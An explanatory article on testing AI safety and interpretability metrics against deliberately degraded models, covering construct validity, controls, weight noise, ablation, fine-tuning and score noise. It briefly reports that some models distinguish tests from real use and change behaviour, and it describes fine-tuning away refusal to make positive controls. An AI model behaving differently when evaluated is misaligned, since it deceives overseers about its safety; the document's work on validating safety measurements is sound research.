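# Testing AI safety and interpretability metrics on deliberately degraded models

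## Why run a safety metric on a degraded model

AI developers and regulators rely on metrics meant to measure how safe a model is, how closely it keeps to its developers' intentions, or how well researchers understand its internals. A degradation test checks such a metric. A researcher makes a degraded copy of the model by damaging it in a known way, predicts how the score should change, and checks the prediction against the result. Sometimes the researcher leaves the model alone and instead damages what the metric scores, such as a written explanation. If a safety score stays high after the researcher has wrecked the model's safety, the metric was measuring something else.

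A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large collection of numbers (its weights) that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs are right. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Nobody can look up a model's true safety the way they can look up its number of weights, so researchers have to measure it indirectly, and those measures need such a check. To assess behaviour, researchers usually use a set of test prompts. To assess inner workings, they use a picture or a second, simpler model that they fit to the first.

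These stand-ins can differ greatly from what they represent. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed rely on isolated single exchanges with the model, which is not how safety-critical systems work in practice. It also found that only 38% tie their definitions or proxies to an established framework, regulation or social standard. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

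### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem first, in measuring anxiety and intelligence. They call such an attribute a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains is a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, unlike a person's height. Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. For a thermometer to have construct validity as a measure of temperature, one requirement is that its reading drops when somebody moves it from hot water to ice.

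Cronbach and Meehl's classic paper, *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), uses the thermometer to show how a measure comes to be trusted. People first trusted the thermometer because its readings agreed with touch, then because the readings were more regular than touch, and finally because a theory of moving particles explained why mercury expands. Much of the evidence in psychology is of the first sort, a correlation between one test and another. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, set a stricter standard, that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause the scores to vary. A degradation test comes close to testing the second condition, because it changes the attribute and checks whether the score changes.

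AI researchers are unusually well placed to test a metric this way because anyone who has a model's weights can damage a copy of them, whereas nobody may damage a person's brain to calibrate a questionnaire. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that several comparisons of this kind require at most one run of the model.

Many language model benchmarks are published without evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 of them and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, even though a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better was enough to count. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Repeatable scores do not make up for the lack of evidence, because a benchmark can reproduce a score exactly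 while missing much of what it is supposed to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### Null models and controls

A null model is a system known to lack the property being measured. Researchers score it for comparison, much like checking that an empty kitchen scale reads zero. For neural networks, the usual null model is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

Laboratory scientists use two kinds of check. A negative control is a case where the metric should detect nothing, and a positive control is a case with a known fault that the metric should detect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) illustrates both with a study of coffee and blood pressure. People who sit quietly should show no change, and people who take a drug that raises blood pressure should show a rise. If either group shows a different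 result, the result for coffee is suspect too.

Running only one of the two controls proves little. For example, a smoke alarm with no battery correctly stays silent in clean air, but it also stays silent when there is smoke.

The same kind of damage can produce either a negative or a positive control, depending on the metric. A network with random weights is a negative control for a method that is supposed to reveal what a network has learned, because it has learned nothing. A chat model that has lost its training to refuse is a positive control for a benchmark of harmful behaviour, because it has a fault that the benchmark ought to detect.

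### The dead salmon

The best-known negative control of recent decades was a dead salmon. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to determine what emotion each person was feeling.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the technique they used, follows a signal that depends on blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The researchers ran a standard analysis. For each voxel they compared the signal while a photo was showing with the signal during rest, and they marked the voxel as active if a difference that large would turn up by chance less than once in a thousand times. They also required active voxels to come in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 passed.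 Several formed a cluster of 81 cubic millimetres inside the brain cavity. The fuller journal paper that followed adds a smaller patch in the spinal column. (Retellings often have the analysis finding regions tied to emotion. The comparison was only photos against rest.)

If you run 8,064 tests, each with a one in a thousand chance of a false alarm, you should expect about eight false alarms from noise alone. A full scan of some 130,000 voxels is almost certain to produce at least one. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their signal, partly because the analysis smooths the image, so false alarms tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. Long-established statistical corrections limit either the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests or the expected share of false alarms among the voxels marked active. When Bennett and colleagues applied both kinds, no active voxels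 remained, even at a lax threshold of 25%.

Statisticians already knew all this. But 67 of the 260 relevant fMRI studies published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 had no such correction, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had used it. Everyone knew the right answer for the salmon in advance, whereas a bright patch in a plausible place in a living volunteer looks like a discovery, and the reader has no independent way to know that it is false. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, which is given for research that makes people laugh and then think, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people in the field think about correction.

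The salmon's problem was easy to fix, though, with a known correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects reports of untrained networks that yield plausible explanations, and warns that no such correction would fix the harder cases, where the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than what the same method finds in a network with random weights. A null model will expose this problem, which a significance test against chance would miss.

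### Four kinds of score

Most of the metrics that researchers have put through degradation tests belong to one of four families.

A saliency map shows which parts of an input mattered to a model's output, according to some method. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) gives the example of a heatmap that highlights the ears in a photo of a cat, from which a viewer concludes that the ears made the network answer "cat". Researchers evaluate such maps by altering the input and observing the output, or by checking how well the highlighted region matches the object's position. Quite often, they just look at the maps.

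A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a sentence is favourable or hostile, from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Researchers usually score a probe by its accuracy on examples it has not seen. High accuracy shows that the activations and the property are correlated but, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions, not that one causes the other inside the model.

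A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few entries, called latents, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each latent stands for one concept. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the common scores: the error in reconstructing the original activations, the share of their variance explained, the average number of latents active at once, and the share of latents that are dead. Researchers often add an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model can predict when a latent is active from a written description of it.

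A behavioural safety benchmark is a list of prompts plus a rule for grading the replies. HarmBench has 400 prompts designed to draw out harmful behaviour. On the public leaderboard HELM Safety, two language models grade each reply on a five-point scale, and the benchmark score is the average. Other benchmarks report an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a judge decides the model has answered. These requests are often disguised.

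A single benchmark score may reflect more than one property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed the HarmBench results of 81 models and found that one underlying tendency to refuse could not account for them. A statistical model with three refusal tendencies (for blunt requests, for requests inside a longer scenario and for copyrighted text) predicted held-out results with an error of 0.258, compared with 0.322 for the best model with one. Anyone planning a degradation test therefore has to decide which of the three tendencies to destroy.

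### What a failure and a pass establish

Running a metric on a degraded model can show that the metric does not measure a property, but it cannot prove that it does. If a score measures a property, destroying the property must make the score worse, so a score that does not get worse was not measuring it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) brought this reasoning into machine learning in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared saliency maps from trained image classifiers with maps from networks that had random weights or had learned from shuffled labels. They argued that if a method's output does not change under such treatment, the method is no use for any task that depends on what the treatment removed.

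The inference depends on the property actually being gone. Cronbach and Meehl gave three possible explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. In a degradation test, either of the last two could be the problem. The dose, meaning the strength of the damage, may have been too small. Adebayo and colleagues also note that a network with random weights still forms non-trivial representations of its input, so an untrained model is not blank.

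A failed test is evidence against one interpretation of a metric's score, but other interpretations may still hold. Suppose a probe classifies the tone of a sentence from an untrained network's activations about as accurately as from a trained network's. Its accuracy is then no evidence that training taught the network about tone, but it still measures how well tone can be recovered from the activations.

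A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Suppose an unlabelled gauge reads lower over a bowl of ice than over a pot of hot water. It may be a thermometer, but it may also be a humidity meter, because the hot water gives off steam. The corrected salmon analysis has the same limitation. It rightly finds nothing in a dead fish, but so would a scanner with a broken detector. If it does find something in a living volunteer, that person differs from the fish in pulse, breathing and movement as well as in social understanding.

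Neural networks make this problem worse because crude damage, such as noise in the weights, can impair a model's caution, grammar and arithmetic all at once. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) discusses work by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. Scores on a benchmark that actually measured capability could therefore drop on a noisy copy of the model, just as scores on a real safety measure should, and the benchmark would pass the test.

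The remedy is to target the damage and check what else it affected. Cronbach and Meehl describe an early case in which Porteus gave a maze test to patients after brain operations. The patients did worse on the maze but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and Porteus argued from this that the maze was the better measure of planfulness. The comparison rules out a general decline, which would have lowered both scores. It does not establish that the maze measures planfulness, because the operation could have affected eyesight or patience, which the maze also requires.

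Each such comparison rules out one rival explanation, but others always remain, which is why Cronbach and Meehl wrote that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'". They gave more weight to many successful predictions of different kinds than to repeated success with one kind. For a degradation test, this means damaging the model in several ways and predicting the result of each. Showing that a metric fails takes less testing. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 18 metrics for written descriptions of single neurons through two simple checks, one for missing labels and one for extra labels, and 13 failed at least one.

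## Choosing the degradation and predicting the score

### Writing the prediction first

Before degrading a model, testers should write down the claim that the metric supports and whether the score should fall, stay level or rise if the claim is true. Almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. For example, testers could explain an unchanged score by saying that the damage was too mild, or a change in the wrong direction by saying that the damaged model had become too abnormal to measure.

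Narrow claims give more definite predictions. "This probe measures understanding" predicts nothing definite, whereas "this probe's accuracy shows that training taught the network to track tone" predicts lower accuracy on an untrained network. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) found that language models' answers depended on the question, rather than on a standing preference for certain answers, in all 21 cases it measured. In eight of those cases, though, the models' position on the quantity under study was indistinguishable from that of random answers. A high consistency score therefore supports the broad claim that a model responds to the question, but not the narrower claim that it responds to the part of the question the experimenter cares about.

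A good prediction also specifies which results would refute it. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) did this well in *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, although they were studying aphasia (language loss after brain damage), not testing a metric. They added noise to a model that names pictures and compared its errors with those of 88 patients. The model chooses words by meaning but cannot assemble them from sounds. They therefore predicted that four kinds of response, such as saying "dog" for "cat", would tend to occur on the same pictures in the model and the patients, and that two kinds of sound-based error would not. They made no prediction about two more kinds because the theory did not settle them. A match on the sound-based errors would have refuted their argument, as would no match on any kind of response. The two sound-based kinds showed no significant match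 (correlations of 0.11 and 0.08), and the other six did (0.32 to 0.50). The prediction was not entirely blind, since the group's earlier work had already found a shortage of one of the sound-based errors.

For some metrics, a worse model gets a higher score, so the prediction should state whether the score will rise or fall. The table pairs some common claims with a suitable degradation for each.

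| Claim | Degradation | Predicted response |
|---|---|---|
| The saliency map shows what the network learned to rely on | Re-randomize the layers one after another, from the output down | Similarity to the original map falls, but only partly until the last layers |
| The saliency map reflects the link between images and labels | Retrain on permuted labels | Similarity to the original map falls |
| The probe reads something that training taught | Re-randomize all weights, including the embeddings | Accuracy falls |
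| The probe reads information from a layer as a whole, not from particular neurons | Rotate the activations at random and refit the probe | Accuracy stays level |
| The autoencoder's latents stand for learned concepts | Re-randomize with matching mean and variance and refit the autoencoder | Auto-interpretability score falls |
| These attention heads perform the task | Ablate them, then ablate equally many random heads instead | Task accuracy falls further with the chosen heads |
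| The attack success rate measures a failure to refuse | Fine-tune away refusal and spare general ability | Rate rises |
| The attack success rate does not depend on unrelated knowledge | Remove knowledge of, say, history | Rate stays level |
| The judge detects misaligned replies, not clumsy ones | Garble some harmless replies | Misalignment score stays level |

The predictions of no change are worth including because they catch a metric that reacts to any damage at all.

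### What a broken model would score

It helps to work out in advance what a useless model would get, because the answer is not always zero. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give an example from R-Judge, a benchmark that asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and say which are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Suppose a fraction π of the records is unsafe. A model that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right π of the time, which gives

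F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records, π, is 0.527, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 real models that Wang and colleagues tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. A model that always answers "safe" scores zero. If noise makes a model repeat one word, its F1 may therefore rise or fall to zero, depending on the word. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on safe and unsafe records, is 0.5 in both cases, so it is much easier to predict.

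Invalid outputs cause a similar problem. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, Wang and colleagues calculated the safety score from valid outputs only, and the share of valid outputs ranged from 38.7% to 100% across models. A badly damaged model's score would be based on only the few valid outputs it produced. The tester should decide beforehand how to count invalid outputs, or calculate the score twice, as Wang and colleagues did, once counting every invalid output as safe and once counting every one as a successful attack.

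The metric also needs enough range to distinguish a positive case from chance. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a test of whether a direction in a model's activations, such as the one that governs refusal, belongs to a group of directions that represent moral content. At one position in one model, directions known to belong to the group scored between 0.40 and 0.47, while the 95th percentile for random directions was 0.557. A low score for the refusal direction at that position therefore could not show that it was outside the group. In another model, random directions scored as high as 0.92 out of a possible 1, which left almost no room for a higher score. Reblitz-Richardson therefore advises running positive controls first.

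### Noise in the weights

The simplest degradation adds random numbers to the weights. For each weight matrix W,

W′ = W + σ·s·ε,

where s is the standard deviation of the entries of W, ε is a matrix of the same shape filled with independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and σ is the dose. The factor s is there because matrices differ in scale, and noise of one fixed size could wipe out one matrix and hardly touch the next. *Controlled Randomness Improves the Performance of Transformer Models* (2023) scales its noise in the same way, though it draws the noise from a uniform distribution. As the title suggests, the aim there was to make fine-tuned models better, so a small dose of noise is not necessarily a degradation.

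The entries of a weight matrix usually average close to zero, in which case σ is also the size of the noise relative to the weights. At σ = 0.1, the noise is a tenth as large as the weights. The noise also increases the spread of the weights from s to s√(1 + σ²), because independent variances add. The increase is 0.5% at σ = 0.1 and 41% at σ = 1. Large doses therefore enlarge the weights as well as scrambling them, and dividing W′ by √(1 + σ²) reverses the enlargement.

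Adding noise to the weights slightly degrades everything the model learned in training. It doesn't change the architecture or the text, and small amounts leave most of the model's abilities intact. It tests whether the score follows a general decline in the model.

Yang and colleagues used multiplicative noise, w′ = w(1 + ε), which changes large weights most and leaves zeros at zero. They preferred it to dropout (switching off units at random), pruning and zeroing because it is graded and because they could apply it to one layer at a time. Even their mildest noise had a standard deviation of 1.1, which is enough to flip the sign of about 18% of the weights it touches. But they applied it to only 10% of the units in a single layer, and the model lost 5 to 10 percentage points of accuracy. With the strongest noise, a standard deviation of 2.0 in all the units of a layer, the model answered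 10% to 25% of questions correctly.

### Random weights

Re-randomization discards the learned weights entirely, but versions of it differ in what they keep. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these versions using Pythia, a family of open language models.

One version replaces each matrix with normally distributed random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the original. This destroys every learned pattern but preserves the overall size of the weights in each layer, which affects how activations grow through the network. A variant randomizes everything except the embeddings, the tables that convert between pieces of text (tokens) and lists of numbers, so the damaged model keeps what it learned about individual tokens. If a score changes little when the embeddings are kept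 but drops when they are randomized too, the score came from the embeddings. Heap and colleagues also used the checkpoint that Pythia's developers saved before training began. It is the most natural untrained model, but its weights may differ in size from the trained ones, so a change in score could be due to that difference rather than to learning.

A fully random network still receives real text, in which some words are more common than others, and a given word still produces the same starting vector each time it appears. Its scores therefore won't necessarily all drop to chance. Several standard scores for sparse autoencoders, for example, barely differed between the random and trained Pythia models.

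A few scores lose their meaning on a random model. One such score measures how well a model still predicts text when a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Heap and colleagues point out that a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement, so nobody can make a useful prediction about this score.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomized networks layer by layer. Randomizing one layer while keeping the others intact shows which layers a score depends on. Randomizing the layers cumulatively, from output to input, produces a series of increasingly randomized networks, ending with a fully random one.

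The right prediction for the early steps of cumulative randomization is a partial change, because some of the network's original behavior survives. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomized the upper part of an image classifier and kept everything up to layer 12. The lower layers still responded weakly to plain surfaces such as the water of a lake, so those areas still had little effect on the output, and an accurate saliency map should still show them as unimportant. Binder and colleagues also randomized a single layer in a network with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, and the network's scores for the 1,000 image classes still correlated with the originals.

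### Shuffled labels and early checkpoints

In label permutation, the researcher shuffles the labels across the training set and trains a new network on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained until the network got more than 95% of the shuffled training labels right. It could do this only by memorizing them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. Shuffling destroys the relationship between inputs and labels but leaves the architecture, the training method, the inputs and the frequency of each label unchanged.

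A network trained on permuted labels still learns something about the inputs. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found that the first-layer filters of an image network come to match the statistics of small image patches whether the labels are real or random. Label permutation therefore tests whether a score depends on the link between inputs and labels, and a score that reflects only the images' appearance should stay about the same. The method requires training another network, which rules it out for most large language models.

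Early checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training, provide a range of degradation levels without extra training, if they are available. Each is a working product of training rather than a damaged model. However, a model learns some abilities long before others, so early checkpoints are not equally weak at everything. Scores also fluctuate between neighbouring checkpoints, so a real trend is easier to see across widely spaced ones. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that, of two common benchmarks, this noise was high on ARC-Challenge and low on HellaSwag.

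For safety metrics, the most useful checkpoint is often the last one before safety training. It has nearly all of the final model's knowledge but little of its trained tendency to refuse requests. Some developers also teach the model to answer questions at the same stage, so the checkpoint may lack that habit too, and a difference in scores may not be due to safety training alone.

### Ablation

Ablation switches off chosen parts of a model and leaves the other weights, the embeddings and the text unchanged. It tests whether a score or behaviour depends on those parts. The result means little without a second ablation of the same number of parts chosen at random, because removing any part of a network may do some harm.

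Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, made this comparison in seven language models. For each of 67 grammatical rules, they found the units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences, set those units to zero, and measured how often the model still preferred the correct sentence.

| Share of units ablated | Accuracy lost, chosen units | Accuracy lost, random units |
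|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 points | 0.97 points |
| 1% | 7.61 points | 1.68 points |
| 5% | 15.17 points | 12.72 points |

At the smallest dose, ablating the chosen units did more than five times as much damage as ablating random ones. At the largest dose, total damage was greatest, but the difference had almost disappeared. Someone who ran only the 5% ablation would have concluded that the chosen units were about as important as random ones. The loss from ablating chosen units also varied widely across models, from 0.76 to 20.91 points at the 1% dose.

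The random ablation has to match the chosen one in size. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), removing 3.8 million chosen attention weights from the first layers of a small model cut the average length of its replies from 27.4 to 2.9, while removing a matching share of weights at random left it at 27.3. The two ablations also have to match in how the deletions are spread, because deleting a whole component can cut a path through the network, whereas the same number of deletions scattered at random leaves every path partly open. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) dealt with this by taking its chosen weights proportionally from all layers and components, so that no single layer took most of the damage.

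The value that replaces an ablated activation also matters. Setting the activation to zero may give the rest of the network a value it never normally receives, and *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that this can cause harm unrelated to the importance of the ablated units. A common alternative is to use the unit's average activation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried both and found larger losses for the chosen units either way. Ablation can also understate a part's importance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that other parts of a network can take over from an ablated one, so an unchanged score does not prove that the part had no role.

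### Noisy inputs, rotated activations and quantization

A researcher can also keep all the trained weights and destroy the input. Heap and colleagues gave each token a fresh random vector every time it occurred, which removes the identities of the words and all the statistics based on them. This tests whether the score depends on the text at all. An auto-interpretability score should be at chance level.

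*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotation of a layer's activations as one treatment. The rotation preserves the distances and angles between activations, but information that one neuron used to carry is now spread over many. A linear probe refitted after the rotation should do as well as before. A score for descriptions of individual neurons should get worse. If it does not, then by this measure the original neurons were no easier to describe than random directions in the layer.

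Quantization saves memory by storing a model's numbers with fewer bits, leaving the architecture unchanged and every weight close to its original value. Developers do it routinely, so it shows how a metric responds to damage that users are likely to encounter. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, quantized Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, and measured its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. It rose from 8.28 to 9.03 with 4-bit weights, and to 13.86 when the activations were 4-bit as well. Quantization offers only a few levels of damage, so it is a poor way to trace how a metric changes as damage increases.

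### Fine-tuning in a known fault

All of the treatments above remove something. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a specific fault can instead add that fault while leaving most of the model's language and knowledge in place. The resulting model can serve as a positive control.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used this approach to check a judge, a language model that grades replies from 0 to 100 for alignment and separately for coherence. The judge first graded references with known answers. It gave the aligned reference 95 for alignment and 98 for coherence. It gave the misaligned reference 0 for alignment but 85 for coherence, so it was not just marking down bad writing. It also graded 400 replies from the model before fine-tuning and found none misaligned. It then flagged about a quarter of the replies from fine-tuned models as misaligned.

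Researchers who study unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model, extend the idea to pools of models that either have or lack that knowledge. All such tests are limited because a deliberate fault may be cruder than an accidental one. A metric that detects a model trained to insult people might still miss one that has learned to flatter them.

### Setting the dose

If the dose is too small, there is no damage for the metric to detect. If it is too large, the model produces gibberish, and almost any score will change. The tester therefore needs to know how quickly the model deteriorates as the dose increases.

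Jerge and Evans (2026), in *NoisyCoconut*, measured this for noise in a model's hidden states, the activations that pass from one step of its computation to the next. Their method uses the noise to produce several lines of reasoning about the same question and trusts the answer if they agree. They defined the dose as the length of the noise vector divided by the length of the hidden state,

σ = ‖ε‖ / ‖h‖,

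and varied it from 0 to 50 in five models. Accuracy held steady at first, then dropped steeply, then levelled off near guessing. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted the results for every model with an R² of at least 0.94, meaning that it accounted for at least 94% of the variation. Jerge and Evans chose a dose of 0.2, where accuracy stayed within 2% to 5% of normal. In a separate check on 1,000 school maths problems, one model actually got 72.0% right with this much noise and 71.0% without it, a difference well within chance.

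That dose suited a method that needs usable answers, but a degradation test needs several doses along the curve. A sensible set includes an undamaged model, one dose on the flat top, at least three on the slope and one at the bottom. Because the curve covers a wide range, the doses should grow by a roughly constant factor, for example 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. If all the doses are on the flat top, even a sound metric will look insensitive.

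Jerge and Evans measured activation noise, and their numbers do not carry over to weight noise. They put the noise in at one point and drew it afresh for each line of reasoning. Weight noise stays the same from one question to the next and affects every layer. With an input x, a noisy layer computes

W′x = Wx + σ·s·εx,

so the error depends on the input, and the next layer receives it and adds its own. A σ of 0.2 could be harmless in one setting and ruinous in the other. Anyone using weight noise should first run a small pilot that measures general accuracy at each dose.

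The symbol σ also has different meanings in different papers. Yang and colleagues define it relative to each individual weight, Liu and colleagues use it for an absolute amount, and *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (2020) uses it for the spread of a layer's random weights before training. That study also altered small networks early in training in several ways and compared the effective size of each change with the resulting performance. The correlations were about −0.7, so size accounted for only about half of the variation in performance. The location of a change also matters. When Yang and colleagues added noise to the first few layers of their model, it classified only about 25% of pictures correctly, compared with about 80% when they added noise to the last layer.

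For these reasons, lost accuracy is a better label for a dose than σ. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) defines a collapse point as the lowest dose at which accuracy drops below a fixed fraction of the model's normal accuracy, though it damages the wording of test problems and not the model. If the fraction is 80%, a model that normally gets 70% right collapses at the lowest dose that takes it below 56%. Testers can then compare a strong model and a weak one, each at its collapse point.

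*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) likewise set a separate range of doses for each model before asking the models whether anyone had disturbed their activations. Undisturbed models answered yes at most 12.6% of the time, and at the top of the noise range most answered yes at least 95.9% of the time. Between these extremes, the rate of yes answers followed a rough sigmoid for five models, but three did less well. The models still responded differently when put on a common scale, so each needs its own curve.

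### General and selective damage

Noise, random weights and early checkpoints all do general damage, so a metric can pass these tests without being specific to safety. The clearest example is test loss, the average error on examples the model did not see in training. Training is meant to reduce this error, so any general damage increases it.

Perplexity, which is test loss for text on a different scale, rose at every step as Liu and colleagues increased the weight noise, from 8.28 to 10.43, 13.89 and 20.75. Attack success rates rose alongside it. Judged by this test alone, perplexity would be an excellent safety metric, although it has no specific connection with safety.

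Whether a real benchmark shares this weakness, and how much, can depend on which of its scores a tester uses. Wang and colleagues found that F1 on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly called safe had a correlation of only 0.16 with MMLU results. General damage to a model would therefore probably lower F1 whether or not it affected safety, but it might hardly change the share of safe records correctly called safe.

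A tester therefore also needs a selective degradation, which removes the property of interest and spares general ability. For a refusal benchmark, this could mean fine-tuning the model to stop refusing or ablating the components that produce refusal. The reverse treatment, which removes an unrelated ability and spares refusal, is just as useful. A sound measure of refusal and test loss respond differently to these treatments:

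| Damage | Sound measure of refusal | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate weight noise that weakens refusal too | Worse | Worse |
| Loss of refusal, with general ability spared | Worse | About level |
| Loss of an unrelated ability, with refusal spared | About level | Worse |

To confirm that the damage was selective, the tester has to measure test loss and accuracy on an ordinary benchmark at every dose, and should decide beforehand how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Selectivity can disappear quickly as the dose grows, as it did in the grammar experiment by Kryvosheieva and colleagues.

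Sometimes a better metric removes part of the problem. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) recommends measures that control for general ability by design, and gives probability forecasts as an example. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a model states and what happens. It gets worse when the model becomes overconfident, but also when the model knows less. Calibration error leaves out the effect of knowing less. A model that loses knowledge and becomes suitably less confident should therefore get a worse Brier score but about the same calibration error, which makes calibration error the better choice for measuring whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

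When no clean selective treatment exists, a tester can compare two kinds of general damage at doses that lower general accuracy by the same amount. Liu and colleagues' results happen to allow this comparison. Average accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks fell from 67.8% to 65.3% when the weights were quantized to 4 bits, and to 64.9% with the mildest weight noise. The attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 10.7% in the intact model to 21.0% after quantization, but only to 14.7% after the noise. Perplexity does not explain the gap either, since it was lower in the quantized model. Something besides general decline therefore affected the attack success rate, but the comparison cannot show whether it was a loss of refusal or some other effect of quantization.

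## Deciding whether a change in score is real

Scores vary even when nobody has damaged the model. An auto-interpretability score depends on which latents the program samples, and a benchmark score depends on which replies the model happens to give. A tester who sees a two-point drop therefore has to know how often an undamaged model's score would fall that much by chance.

### The metric's own noise

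Scoring one unchanged object several times with different random seeds (the numbers that start off a program's random choices) shows how much a metric's scores vary when the object stays the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested SAEBench, the standard set of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, this way, running each evaluation five times on the same autoencoder.

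The standard deviation of the five scores, s, is roughly their typical distance from the average. Suppose a tester now runs the metric once on an intact object and once on a degraded one. Both scores are noisy, so the difference between them has twice the variance of a single score, and its standard deviation is s√2. If the tester knew the true standard deviation, a difference of more than 1.96 times that amount would arise by luck only 5% of the time. But five runs give only a rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6s to 2.9s. Chanin therefore replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the matching value from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of runs:

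smallest reliable difference = 2.776 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The table applies this to two SAEBench scores. TPP (targeted probe perturbation) removes the latents that most affect a probe for one category, such as one profession, and measures how much more that probe's accuracy drops than the accuracy of probes for other categories. The "top-50" version removes 50 latents.

| Score | Average of five runs | s | Smallest reliable difference |
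|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The auto-interpretability score has to change by only 2% of its value to clear the threshold, but the TPP score has to change by 88%. A single run before and after would therefore not reliably show that an autoencoder had lost three quarters of its TPP score.

Averaging more runs of each object lowers the threshold. For S runs each, Chanin's general formula is t × s × √(2/S), where t comes from the t distribution with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This gives 2.27s for three runs each and 1.46s for five. Chanin also offers shortcuts of 1.6s and 1.0s, respectively, but these are smaller than the formula's values. With five runs each, the threshold for TPP top-50 falls from 0.083 to 0.031.

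Testers should measure s on their own objects, because it can vary widely from one to another. For TPP top-50, s was 0.025 on one autoencoder for the model Gemma-2-2b and 0.003 on one for Llama-3.1-8B. Damage can also change s. In a smaller trial with three runs each, the standard deviation of TPP top-10 was 0.029 for an intact autoencoder and 0.004 for one with random weights. When the standard deviations of the intact and damaged objects, s₁ and s₂, differ this much, √(s₁² + s₂²) should replace s√2.

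### Other sources of noise

Rerunning the metric on one damaged model does not show how much the result depends on the specific damage. Another draw of weight noise at the same dose, or another fine-tuning run, would produce a different damaged model.

Variation between training runs can be the largest source of noise. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open chat models on answers to medical questions, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all, and measured traits such as power-seeking from the models' activations. Choosing different test prompts changed these measurements by only 1% to 3%, but repeating the fine-tuning on the same data with a different seed changed some of them by about 20% of the full effect. Error bars that covered only the prompts would therefore have been far too narrow. *Certifying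 Compressed Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that resampling the test questions within one seed does not capture the uncertainty between seeds. A tester should make several damaged copies at each level of damage and use the number of copies, not the number of questions, as the sample size when judging the effect of that damage.

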